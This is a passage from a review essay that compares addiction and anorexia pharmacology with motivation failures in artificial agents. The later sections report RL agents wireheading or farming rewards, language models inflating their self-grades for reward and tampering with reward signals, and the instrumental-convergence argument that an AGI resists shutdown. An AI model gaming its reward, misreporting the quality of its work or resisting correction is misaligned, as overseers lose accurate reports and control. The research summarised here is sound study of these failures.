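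The first randomized trial of this type of drug in people with alcohol use disorder tested exenatide, an older example, in 127 patients for 26 weeks. *Effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists on psychiatric disorders* reports no significant difference in heavy drinking days between the exenatide and placebo groups. Among patients with obesity, those taking exenatide had fewer heavy drinking days than those on placebo, but a benefit seen in only one subgroup is often due to chance. Only 58 patients completed the trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*.

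In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people who were not trying to cut down. After eight weeks, the researchers invited them to a laboratory where they could have their favourite drink, or earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting. Those on semaglutide drank less, with a medium to large effect, but the main comparison included only 25 people because others chose not to drink or missed the session. Over the whole trial, semaglutide reduced craving and the number of drinks on days when people drank. It did not reduce the number of drinking days, and the fall in average daily drinks could have been due to chance.

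The Copenhagen team behind the exenatide trial tried again with semaglutide at the full weight-loss dose. For *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 people who had obesity and wanted treatment, and all of them also received talking therapy. At the start, they drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. After 26 weeks, the semaglutide group had about 12 fewer heavy drinking days a month and the placebo group about 8 fewer, an estimated benefit of about four days. A blood marker of recent drinking fell in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group, so the result doesn't rest only on what patients reported.

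Many of the patients could probably guess what they were taking. Nausea affected 57 percent of the semaglutide group and 7 percent of the placebo group, and the semaglutide group lost an average of 11.2 kilograms, compared with 2.2 on placebo. Five people on placebo left the trial because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is unlikely to explain the reduction in drinking because the nausea was mostly temporary. In the semaglutide group, people who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. Alcohol is high in calories, so part of the effect may be a weaker appetite for calories in general.

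Results from two more trials came out in July 2026. In one, Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado gave 50 people semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that the trial missed its main target of reducing people's craving when they saw alcohol in the laboratory, but the semaglutide group had fewer heavy drinking days. Fierce Biotech reported on the other trial, which tested pemvidutide, an Altimmune drug that imitates the hormones GLP-1 and glucagon.

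| Trial | Result on the main outcome | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, 127 people, 26 weeks | No significant difference in heavy drinking days | Fewer heavy drinking days in people with obesity |
| Semaglutide injections at low doses, 48 people, 9 weeks | Less alcohol drunk in the laboratory | Less craving; no significant change in average daily drinks |
| Semaglutide injections at full dose, 108 people, 26 weeks | Heavy drinking days down 41.1 percentage points, against 26.4 with placebo | Less craving; no change in smoking |
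| Semaglutide tablets, 50 people, 8 weeks | No significant difference in craving at the sight of alcohol | Fewer heavy drinking days; no significant change in average daily drinks |
| Pemvidutide injections, 24 weeks | 4.2 fewer heavy drinking days a week, against 2.75 with placebo | More days without alcohol |

In both of the smaller semaglutide trials, people drank less on the days they drank, but their average daily drinks did not fall significantly. One might expect this if the drug made people feel they had had enough, as it does with food, but did not stop them from wanting the first glass. In the longer Copenhagen trial, days without alcohol rose more with semaglutide than with placebo, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Larger trials should settle whether these drugs help people abstain. Eli Lilly is testing a related drug, brenipatide, in two trials and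 plans to enrol 1,100 patients in each.

Results for other addictive drugs are weaker. *GLP-1–targeted therapies for alcohol and other substance use disorders* (Leggio and Simmons, 2026) describes the trials with smokers as mixed. Exenatide added to a nicotine patch helped people quit, but dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, did not. In a third trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Daily Cigarette Use* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2026), semaglutide reduced craving for nicotine but not the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Treatment also made little difference to how much the 31 smokers in the Copenhagen trial smoked. In an experiment described in *Neuroendocrinology meets addiction*, 13 people addicted to cocaine took just as much of it after a single small dose of exenatide, but this was a poor test because patients normally take the drug for months.

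According to Leggio and Simmons, the best-supported explanation is that GLP-1 drugs reduce dopamine signalling in reward areas, which makes both food and alcohol less rewarding. Another class of diabetes drugs slows the breakdown of the body's own GLP-1, but did not reduce drinking in mice, rats or people. A strong, constant artificial signal may therefore have effects that the natural hormone does not. If semaglutide weakened reward in general, some patients would probably become depressed, as some did on rimonabant. So far the evidence is reassuring. Depression scores did not differ between groups in the 2025 trial, and European regulators concluded in 2024 that the available evidence did not show that GLP-1 drugs cause suicidal thoughts.

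### Leptin as a treatment for anorexia

Hebebrand, Milos and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Trials Required to Assess Potential Benefits and Side Effects of Treatment*, argue for treating anorexia with leptin, even though leptin normally reduces appetite. Their reason is that low leptin is the main hormonal signal of starvation, and they think this signal causes some of the restlessness, low mood and rigid thinking in anorexia. If so, giving leptin might relieve those symptoms before a patient has gained any weight, and a calmer patient might find it easier to eat.

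Their strongest evidence is from animals. When members of this group gave leptin to underfed rats, the rats did not develop the usual hyperactivity. The relation is less simple in patients, whose activity is highest when leptin is moderately low and falls when it is very low. Hebebrand and colleagues also suggest that leptin could make dieting and exercise less rewarding, because it acts on dopamine neurons.

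Children born unable to make the hormone leptin are constantly hungry and become severely obese, and injections of it end their extreme hunger within hours. In 1995 Amgen bought the rights to leptin, hoping to use it to treat ordinary obesity. But most people with obesity turned out to have plenty of leptin already, and more of it made little difference because their brains had stopped responding to it.

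In 2020 Gabriella Milos and colleagues reported on three women severely ill with anorexia who received metreleptin, a manufactured form of leptin, for up to 14 days. Depression improved quickly in all three. In two, the urge to move, the constant thoughts of food and the fear of gaining weight also decreased. The change in fear is surprising because fear of weight gain looks like the most learned and personal part of the illness, yet a hormone may have weakened it within days.

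But these women were in treatment, knew they were receiving an unusual new drug, and had doctors who hoped it would work. Any of these could lift someone's mood for two weeks. Milos and colleagues said that only placebo-controlled trials could confirm the benefit. The controlled trials that Hebebrand and colleagues cite tested leptin in women whose periods had stopped but who had no current eating disorder, so they provide little evidence about fear of food. Leptin could also reduce appetite in a patient for whom losing more weight would be dangerous, and doctors would have to watch for this in any trial.

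### How regulators test for abuse potential

Before a new drug that acts on the brain is approved, its makers usually have to assess its abuse potential, meaning how likely people are to take it for its pleasant or mind-altering effects. Researchers first check which receptors the drug binds to and whether it resembles a known drug of abuse. Then they test it in animals. In a self-administration test, a rat learns to press a lever for injections of a drug such as cocaine, which the experimenters then replace with the new drug. If the rat presses more for the new drug than it would for salt water, the new drug is rewarding.

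Drug discrimination tests measure whether a new drug feels like a familiar one. For example, researchers train a rat to press the left lever for food after an injection of morphine and the right lever after an injection of salt water. They then inject the new drug. If the rat presses the left lever, the drug probably feels something like morphine to it.

If these results cause concern, the company usually runs a study with people who already use drugs recreationally. Each volunteer receives the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on different days, without knowing which is which, and rates how much they like the effect at that moment. On the usual scale, 0 means strong disliking, 50 means neutral and 100 means strong liking. A new opioid that scored 80 when morphine scored 82 and the placebo scored 51 would face strict legal controls.

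These methods are good at identifying drugs that resemble known ones. Rats and monkeys readily give themselves cocaine, amphetamine, heroin and most other drugs that people misuse. But the methods produce mistakes in both directions. Animals rarely work for LSD, and experimenters have struggled to get rats to take the active ingredient of cannabis, though people use both. The painkiller tramadol looked fairly safe in early studies that injected it into experienced opioid users. People usually swallow it, and the liver then turns more of it into a stronger opioid. The United States allowed tramadol to be sold from 1995 without the controls that apply to most opioids, and added them only in 2014, after widespread misuse.

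Regulators in earlier decades had to wait for harm to appear. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, amphetamine went on sale for obesity and the sleep disorder narcolepsy in 1939, the first report of harm came in 1957, and the first country withdrew the drug in 1973. Modern tests would have identified that risk before any patient took it.

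These tests would not have revealed most of the effects described above, because they measure whether people or animals will seek the drug itself. A patient who takes pramipexole as prescribed and gambles away their savings is not abusing pramipexole. Rats do give themselves the drug, as Michel Engeln and colleagues reported in 2013, and some Parkinson's patients take more medicine than they should. But a positive result would have warned regulators that patients might misuse the tablets, not that they might gamble compulsively. Rimonabant would raise even less concern, because a drug that dulls reward gives people no reason to take more of it.

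Ordinary clinical trials could have found the compulsions if researchers had asked about them. If 17 percent of patients on an agonist have a disorder and 7 percent of other patients do, a trial with 200 people in each group should contain about 34 cases in one and 14 in the other. A trial of a few months would find fewer, since the disorders often take longer to develop, but the effect was common enough to detect without millions of prescriptions. Trial staff recorded movement, nausea and sleepiness, but had no questionnaire about gambling. The rimonabant trials, by contrast, did record changes in mood, and American and European regulators drew different conclusions from them. *Therapeutically relevant rimonabant exposure drives epigenetic remodeling in neuronal cells* notes that psychiatric side effects of many kinds of drug are often discovered only in the last large trials or after approval.

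### Which effects could anyone have predicted?

A fair judgment of whether an effect was foreseeable depends on what researchers had published before it appeared, and on what else the same reasoning would have led them to expect. Once the effect is known, it is easy to find a biological reason for it and to feel that someone should have predicted it.

By 1997, scientists had known for decades that dopamine is involved in reward. Since about 1970, doctors had also reported heightened sexual interest in some patients on levodopa. Scientists could therefore reasonably have expected a drug acting on dopamine receptors to disturb motivation in some patients, and drug companies could have asked about this in their trials. But the biology gave scientists no reason to predict gambling and shopping in particular. Dopamine's role in addiction would more naturally have led them to predict that patients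 would crave the tablets, which happens less often than the other compulsions combined. They would also have had little reason to expect levodopa to be so much safer than the agonists.

Experiments with animals might have narrowed this down. In a 2012 study by Sandra Rokosik and Celeste Napier, rats chose between a small certain reward and a larger uncertain one. Pramipexole made them choose the uncertain reward more often, whether or not they had the brain damage that imitates Parkinson's disease. Researchers could have run a similar experiment in the 1990s, but Rokosik and Napier knew to test for gambling because patients had already lost money to it. An earlier team would have had to pick gambling from a long list of possible tests.

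Rimonabant's effect on mood was easier to foresee. CB1 receptors are present throughout the circuits that control emotion, and by 2002 several teams had found that mice bred without the receptor were more anxious or more vulnerable to stress. Those findings gave reason to expect trouble, but the published evidence became mixed in 2005, when Sanofi's own scientists reported that rimonabant acted like an antidepressant in a standard rodent test. There was enough evidence to justify asking every volunteer about depression, but not enough to predict that about one person in ten would be affected.

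The reduction in drinking on GLP-1 drugs is the best example of a real prediction. In 1979 Marilyn Carroll and colleagues reported that hungry rats take more of various drugs, which made it plausible that a fullness signal would reduce drug-taking. Leggio and Simmons date the first animal studies of GLP-1 drugs with alcohol, nicotine and stimulants to 2012 and 2013, years before semaglutide became famous. Human trials have since at least partly confirmed the prediction for alcohol. The animal studies also suggested benefits for nicotine and cocaine, but the human results for those drugs are mixed or negative so far.

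Rimonabant also reduced drinking in mice and rats. *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of alcohol use disorder* reports that in a 12-week trial with 260 people, 41.5 percent of those on rimonabant relapsed, compared with 47.7 percent on placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. The GLP-1 studies therefore don't prove that animal experiments predict human motivation, since nearly identical animal evidence misled people about rimonabant.

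## Do artificial agents with designed drives fail in similar ways?

Researchers can write an artificial agent's reward function, train many copies of the agent from different random starting points, then change one term and train again. This is very close to changing one of a person's innate drives and raising the same person again, which nobody can do. If ordinary learning from sensible rewards tends to produce harmful motivations, it should sometimes do so in these agents.

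Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Wireheading is a kind of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the reward signal or its measurement instead of doing the task. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, it could hack its reward by emptying the bin and refilling it, or wirehead by rewriting the counter that records its points. The term "wireheading" comes from the wires implanted in rats' brains in experiments like Olds and Milner's.

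### A drug in the game of Snake

In the video game Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. The snake grows each time it eats a seed, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. In a 2018 study, Behzadan and colleagues added a "drug" that could give a larger immediate reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster, which made it harder to steer for the rest of the game.

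The grid had 64 squares, and the snake started with a length of 4.

| Item | Reward | Growth in squares | Reward per square of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Inactive drug | 0 | 0 | none |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 | 15 |

A perfect player would eat only seeds, because filling the 60 free squares that way earns 1,200, while eating seven strong drugs nearly fills the grid and earns only 840.

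The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times with each version of the drug. Those with the inactive drug earned the most. Those with the weak or strong drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers saw a bias towards short-term reward, but also suggested that the agents had settled on a mediocre strategy that more exploration might have improved.

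This is weak evidence of anything like addiction. An agent that ate whatever it came across would also eat about as many drugs as seeds. The inactive drug did not lengthen the snake, so the agents that scored best were also playing an easier game. A fairer comparison would have included a drug that lengthened the snake but gave no reward.

The experiment's design also built in much of the result. The researchers defined addiction as preferring an action that gives more reward now but leaves the agent worse off later, then looked for rewards that would guarantee this preference. Their formula guarantees it only when (k − 1) ÷ discount is greater than the number of free squares, where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of a seed's. For the strong drug, this is (6 − 1) ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6, far below the 60 free squares, although the paper presents that version as meeting the condition. The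 agents could still have become "addicted", because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the experiment did not test the formula.

The drug was also just a larger reward whose value an agent could learn exactly, so it lacked the central feature of Redish's model, a surge that learning cannot cancel. Heyman's example of the evenings is a closer match, since each dose looks better at the time and makes the future worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 20 steps away counted for only 12 percent of its value, so the agents had little reason to avoid a crash much later in the game.

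### A need that the agent can reset

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a reward much closer to hunger. In one task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid world had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the other, KeyCorridor, it had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The reward for success was at most 1, and was smaller the longer the agent took.

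The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, began at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, any fall in the drive gave the agent an equal reward, and any rise gave it an equal penalty. Satisfying these needs would normally lead the agent towards the key and the door.

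With this kind of reward, the total an agent earns from relief equals the drive's starting level minus its final level, however the drive moves in between. For example, if the drive falls from 0.75 to 0.30, climbs to 0.45 and then falls to 0, the agent earns 0.45, loses 0.15 and earns another 0.45, for a total of 0.75. No agent can earn more than that from relief in one attempt.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action, in effect a button, that reset all three needs to zero without a penalty. Pressing it is wireheading, because it changes the state used to calculate the reward. The agents still had no good reason to abandon the task, because on every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could press the button once or twice, solve the task and earn a total reward of at least 1.46, about twice what it could earn without solving it.

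The agents learned through PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The results below are counts of separate training runs, each two million steps long.

| Task | Runs that learned the task without the button | Runs that learned it with the button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In one DoorKey setting, Metoyer also trained agents without needs, and 11 of 20 runs learned the task. All 20 runs learned it when the agents had needs but no button, and only one did when they had both. The artificial drives therefore helped until the agent could satisfy them directly.

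These agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not press the button compulsively. They pressed it on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on how fast the needs grew and on one training setting. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14 percent. In DoorKey they picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they received at least 93 percent of the maximum reward available from relief.

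Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random already presses the button often enough to stay satisfied, so learning can do little more to meet its needs. The frequent small rewards for relief may also mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this explanation. Nearly all the DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal by chance, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there.

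A small price on the button changed the outcome.

| Cost of each press | DoorKey runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Before training, Metoyer wrote down a prediction that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed at a cost of 0.1. Of the paper's 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. Knowing the reward function, the algorithm and the best possible strategy was not enough to predict what the agents would learn.

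Some DoorKey agents without a button instead dropped the key and picked it up again repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming. It is reward hacking but not wireheading, since the agent acts on the world and its needs change in the usual way. Farming appeared in no runs when the needs grew slowly, but in 18 of 20 at one of the faster rates. Farming was also a poor way to earn reward. In recordings of agents whose needs grew fastest, the other two needs stayed close to their maximum and the total reward from needs was negative.

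Farming depended on details that seem unrelated to motivation. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all later stopped. In DoorKey, farming disappeared when Metoyer turned off a setting that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience. But without that setting, agents that had only the task reward never learned DoorKey.

Metoyer's experiments were small, with two simple tasks, one algorithm and nearly the same configuration throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost at random. The button was always within reach. Metoyer did not check that solving the task earned more reward until training was over, and then did so on 200 layouts per task. The program failed to detect doors opening during the first attempt in each training environment,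 and it is impossible to tell from the records how much this mattered.

An older experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues produced a similar result using a reward with no ceiling. They rewarded an agent for encountering things it could not predict, then gave it a way to change the channel on a television showing unpredictable images. The television greatly slowed the agent's learning. Metoyer's results suggest that adding a ceiling does not remove this kind of problem.

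### Rewards that stop at enough

Some researchers hope that limited rewards will make AI safer. An agent rewarded for getting as much of something as possible may go to extremes to get a little more, while an agent rewarded for getting enough can stop. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) distinguishes two ways to limit a reward. A homeostatic goal has a target range, and the agent loses points for being below or above it. A goal with diminishing returns has no upper limit, but each extra unit adds less reward than the one before.

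Diminishing returns encourage balance. Suppose an agent can collect 16 coins, in any mixture of gold and silver. If each coin is worth 1 point, every mixture scores 16. If the score is instead the square root of the number of gold coins plus the square root of the number of silver coins, 16 gold coins score 4 and eight of each score about 5.7.

Pihlakas built eight main test environments around these ideas, plus a simpler one in which more food is always better. In the 2025 version, Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms for about a million steps in each environment, then tested them on layouts they had not seen. The comparison agents were one that acted at random, a program with hand-written rules, and the language model GPT-4o-mini, which received text descriptions of the scene.

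| Environment | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink within a range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |

The best learners were almost perfect when more was always better, but barely better than chance when they had to stay within a range. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. Training and testing on the same layout helped a little, raising the best score for food alone to −72.9. GPT-4o-mini had only one test per environment. The average scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little.

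These experiments test whether current methods can teach an agent to pursue a limited goal, but they can't show whether an agent that learned to do so would be safer. Pihlakas argues that the agents should not be able to game the scoring, because it combines several goals and limits the value of excess. Metoyer's experiment casts doubt on how far this protection extends, because its agents neglected their task even when a ceiling removed the incentive to do so. However, Pihlakas's agents had no button for resetting their own hunger, so Metoyer's result is a warning about other designs and does not refute Pihlakas's scoring system.

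The hormetic proposal draws directly on theories of addiction. Hormesis is a pattern in which a small amount of something helps and a large amount harms. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) produces this pattern with Solomon and Corbit's opponent processes. Each time an agent repeats an action, a model of human feeling adds a short pleasant reaction and a longer unpleasant one. The total stays positive if the agent waits between repetitions, but turns negative if it repeats the action so quickly that the unpleasant reactions build up.

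Henry's group used the example of an AI that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. They wanted it to make about one an hour, so they adjusted the strength of the unpleasant reaction until the total of the pleasant and unpleasant reactions peaked at 0.9 paperclips an hour. The total became negative above about 1.5 an hour. For a single batch, they set the peak at 5 paperclips. To cover other actions, the AI would consult a database of such curves and ask people about any action unlike those already in it.

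No agent learns in these simulations. The researchers chose a sensible number of paperclips and found a curve that peaks there. This shows that opponent processes can express a limit, but not that a trained agent would respect one. The method also requires someone to know the right limit for each action.

Addiction is a reason for caution about the hormetic scheme, because in Koob's theory people take more of a drug to escape the unpleasant reaction that follows the pleasant one. The scheme avoids this only if the agent adds up the whole future course of both reactions before it acts. An agent that gave more weight to the next few minutes could repeat an action to escape its after-effects, as the drug user does.

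### Language models trained on reward

Language models first learn by predicting human text, and their developers often train them further on reward. An experiment on a language model can involve new learning from reward, or it may only prompt a finished model and record its answers. The difference matters because a finished model may reproduce a pattern of human behaviour it learned from text.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) used reward to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing simple arithmetic and summarising news articles. In the first condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

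When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for summaries exceeded their actual accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't. More than half of the inflation was overconfidence that appeared even when high grades weren't rewarded, and rewarding them added about 0.37.

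The experiment shows reward strengthening a false report, but the setup made this outcome very likely. A top grade always earned the maximum reward, and the model had to give a grade every time. The reward did not depend on the quality of the summaries, so there was no reason for them to improve. Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which shows that a model can manipulate its reward and still do the task.

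*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar loss caused by a faulty measure, without any wireheading. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an AI agent that looked for missing tax clauses, and it kept the versions that a language model judge scored highest. A wrong label in the test data made correct warnings look like false alarms. The program removed the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. The program was selecting between sets of instructions, and the agent's underlying model did not learn from reward.

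Metoyer compares the failures in DoorKey with those in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao. Their language-model agents sometimes exploited the rules in text versions of small grid worlds designed for safety tests. According to Metoyer's summary, agents trained on reward got stuck on strategies that earned high reward early on, before they had found safer ones. Encouraging a little more random exploration had no effect, and encouraging a lot made training unstable. However, in their version of a task with a sometimes absent supervisor, cheating also earned more reward, whereas neglecting the task in DoorKey earned less.

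Metoyer also cites two studies in which the line between reward hacking and wireheading is harder to draw. In 2026 Hilda Osei reported that a simulated cleaning agent had learned to game a cheap sensor, earning almost the maximum reward without ever achieving its real objective. Such an agent exploits a gap in the measure if it leaves dirt where the sensor can't detect it, but it is wireheading if it covers the sensor, because that interferes with the measurement itself. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. This suggests that reward hacking can lead to wireheading, at least in models that have learned from reward.

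### Language models that gamble

Other experiments record how already trained models play a game. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet on 30 percent of plays. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so the best choice was not to play. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the models could bet any amount from $5 to $100.

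With the fixed stake, no model lost all its money in more than 3.1 percent of games. When the models chose their own stakes, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 percent of games, depending on the model. After a loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58 percent on average, compared with 10 percent in the fixed-stake games, where the share rises automatically because there is less money left. In a second game, telling the models to set their own goals roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent, and the models often raised their goals as they played.

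A further test with one model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified the choice that did the most damage.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 stake every round | 2% |
| Model chooses a stake of up to $70 once | 5% |
| Model chooses a stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Model chooses any stake it can afford every round | 80% |

With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss. When it could change the stake, it kept playing for about 16 rounds. This resembles loss chasing, in which a gambler bets more to win back what they have lost.

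Unlike a person, who might learn to gamble through wins and losses, the models had fixed weights throughout the game and could respond to earlier results only because those results were in the text they read. They may have been imitating human writing, which contains many accounts of gamblers chasing losses. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding an example of a player who raised the stakes, which increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply copying an example they were given, but little evidence about whether they were imitating patterns absorbed during training.

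Du (2025), in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models*, asserts that problem gambling and risk-taking by language models have a similar cause, pressure to maximise reward. Lee's results don't fit this well, because in the second game, telling the models to set a goal affected bankruptcies, but telling them to maximise their final reward had almost no effect. However, telling a model to maximise reward is different from training it on reward, and developers may have strengthened some of these habits when they trained the models to give answers that people liked.

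In two of the models, Lee and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity before bold bets with its activity before cautious ones, then added the difference to its activity during later games. Both models then bet a larger share of their money, and removing the same pattern made them bet less. The pattern therefore influences the bets, but the test can't show whether it came from human text or from later training. All six models are smaller and older than the best ones available now.

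Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku long tasks in which they had to keep a quantity near a target or balance several goals. The models received their rewards as text and were not trained on them. They understood the goals and often behaved well for many steps, but later tended to ignore the targets, maximise a single quantity or repeat their own earlier actions. A model that copies the recent pattern in its text could fail this way without having acquired a drive to maximise anything.

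### Comparison with the human disorders

The comparison with addiction and anorexia depends on both what the agents did and how they came to do it.

| Experiment | New learning from reward? | Resemblance to a human disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Snake with a drug | Yes | Possible preference for a short-term gain, but no surge that learning cannot cancel |
| Needs with a reset button | Yes | Relief displaces the task, but without compulsive pursuit |
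| Dropping and regrabbing a key | Yes | Costly repetition that relieves one need and neglects others |
| Self-graded answers | Yes | Reward strengthens an action that no longer serves its purpose |
| Slot machines | No | Loss chasing and rising goals |
| Long tasks with targets | No | Excess after a period of normal behaviour |

The self-grading models come closest to sharing a mechanism with a human or animal disorder. Like Olds's rats at the pedal, they came to repeat an action because it was rewarded, even though the reward was no longer tied to anything useful. But Africa and Ting's results don't show whether the behavior persists, and persistence is what makes addiction so harmful. A closer test would be to stop rewarding the models for high grades and measure how long they kept inflating them.

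Metoyer's agents with a button never developed a strong preference for anything, unlike people with addictions, who can be resourceful and single-minded in getting a drug. A small penalty was enough to prevent the failure, but Metoyer applied it from the start of training, whereas most people face a drug's worst consequences after they have learned to want it.

The agents that kept picking up a key look more like animals with a compulsion. They served one need while others went unmet, much like rats that run on a wheel while they starve. But the causes are probably different. Hungry rats probably run in search of food, whereas the agents' habit depended on how a program rescaled its batches of data, which has no obvious counterpart in a brain.

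None of these experiments reproduces anorexia. Several agents failed to keep a need within its range, but none learned to resist a need that was growing stronger. To test for this, researchers could build an agent for which food becomes more rewarding as its hunger grows, then temporarily reward it for refusing to eat. If the agent kept refusing after that reward stopped and its hunger increased, its behavior would be much closer to the human disorder than the failures seen so far.

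## What do these disorders imply about a brain-like AGI's values?

With so little evidence from artificial agents, the case that a brain-like AGI could acquire harmful values nobody expected depends mostly on reasoning from people. It has four steps:

1. A person's adult motivations come from innate drives together with experience.
2. A small change in either can lead to motivations that do serious harm.
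3. A brain-like AGI will differ from people in both its drives and its experience.
4. Its values may therefore surprise its designers.

A surprising value might be harmless, like a person's unexpected love of stamps, and the steps don't establish how likely a dangerous one is. Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, adds an argument called instrumental convergence. An agent that wants almost any lasting result, such as a cure for cancer, has reason to stop people from switching it off or reprogramming it, and to gather money and influence, because these help it get that result. If so, a mistaken value in a very capable AGI could do far more damage than the same mistake in a person. The argument applies to agents that care how the world will be weeks or years from now, and Byrnes accepts that people have both such aims and others.

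### Drives, experience and inheritance

Other researchers also accept the first step. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI safety, proposed shard theory, in which human values grow out of simple innate rewards. *Shard Theory*, a review that compares the idea with psychology and neuroscience, describes their example of a baby who likes juice. The taste of sugar produces a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby has just done, such as grabbing a juice pouch in front of it. Later the baby learns to turn round for a pouch it can't see. The resulting bundle of learned tendencies is called a shard, and it is most active in situations like those in which it formed. Turner and Pope think this is why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

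According to the review, shard theory ignores top-down influences, so values may be learned less locally than the theory suggests. Anorexia may be an example, since context alone doesn't easily explain why a patient would apply the same rule about food at home, at school and in hospital.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory treats the mind as too much of a blank slate. In twin studies, genes account on average for about half of the differences between people in a trait, and they influence political, religious and moral values as well as addiction and anorexia. For some traits, the genetic share grows with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller would expect this share to fall with age if genes supplied only a few crude rewards at birth and experience shaped the rest of the mind.

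Byrnes replied in the discussion of Miller's essay, *The heritability of human values* (2022), that his model predicts this pattern. Two people with similar innate rewards will tend to settle into similar lives, but this takes time, so the influence of genes should grow with age. Innate rewards can also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty. But he doubts that genes could specify an adult's wants one by one. A person can like a certain chocolate, a certain river and 5,000 other things without having a gene for each. He guesses that a few thousand lines of code could describe the innate rewards, while a full description of an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

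Pope replied that he would also guess that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Shard theory is about how genes have this influence, given that they can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a learned concept such as death.

These replies are enough to defend the first step. Heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, so it can't show whether genes act through rewards or through something more detailed. Miller's objection is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to copy human values. If humans evolved many specialised mechanisms for recognising kin, detecting cheats and choosing mates, as he believes, designers would have more to copy and could more easily leave something out.

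### How small a change is enough?

Addiction and anorexia are the main evidence for the second step, but few of the changes behind them are clearly small. Heroin cheap and pure enough to smoke was a large change in a soldier's surroundings, and a tablet that activates dopamine receptors all day is a large change to a drive. The Geneva mice are better evidence, because nearly identical animals responded to the same shocks in opposite ways. A slightly larger penalty for pressing the button was also enough to make Metoyer's agents learn their task.

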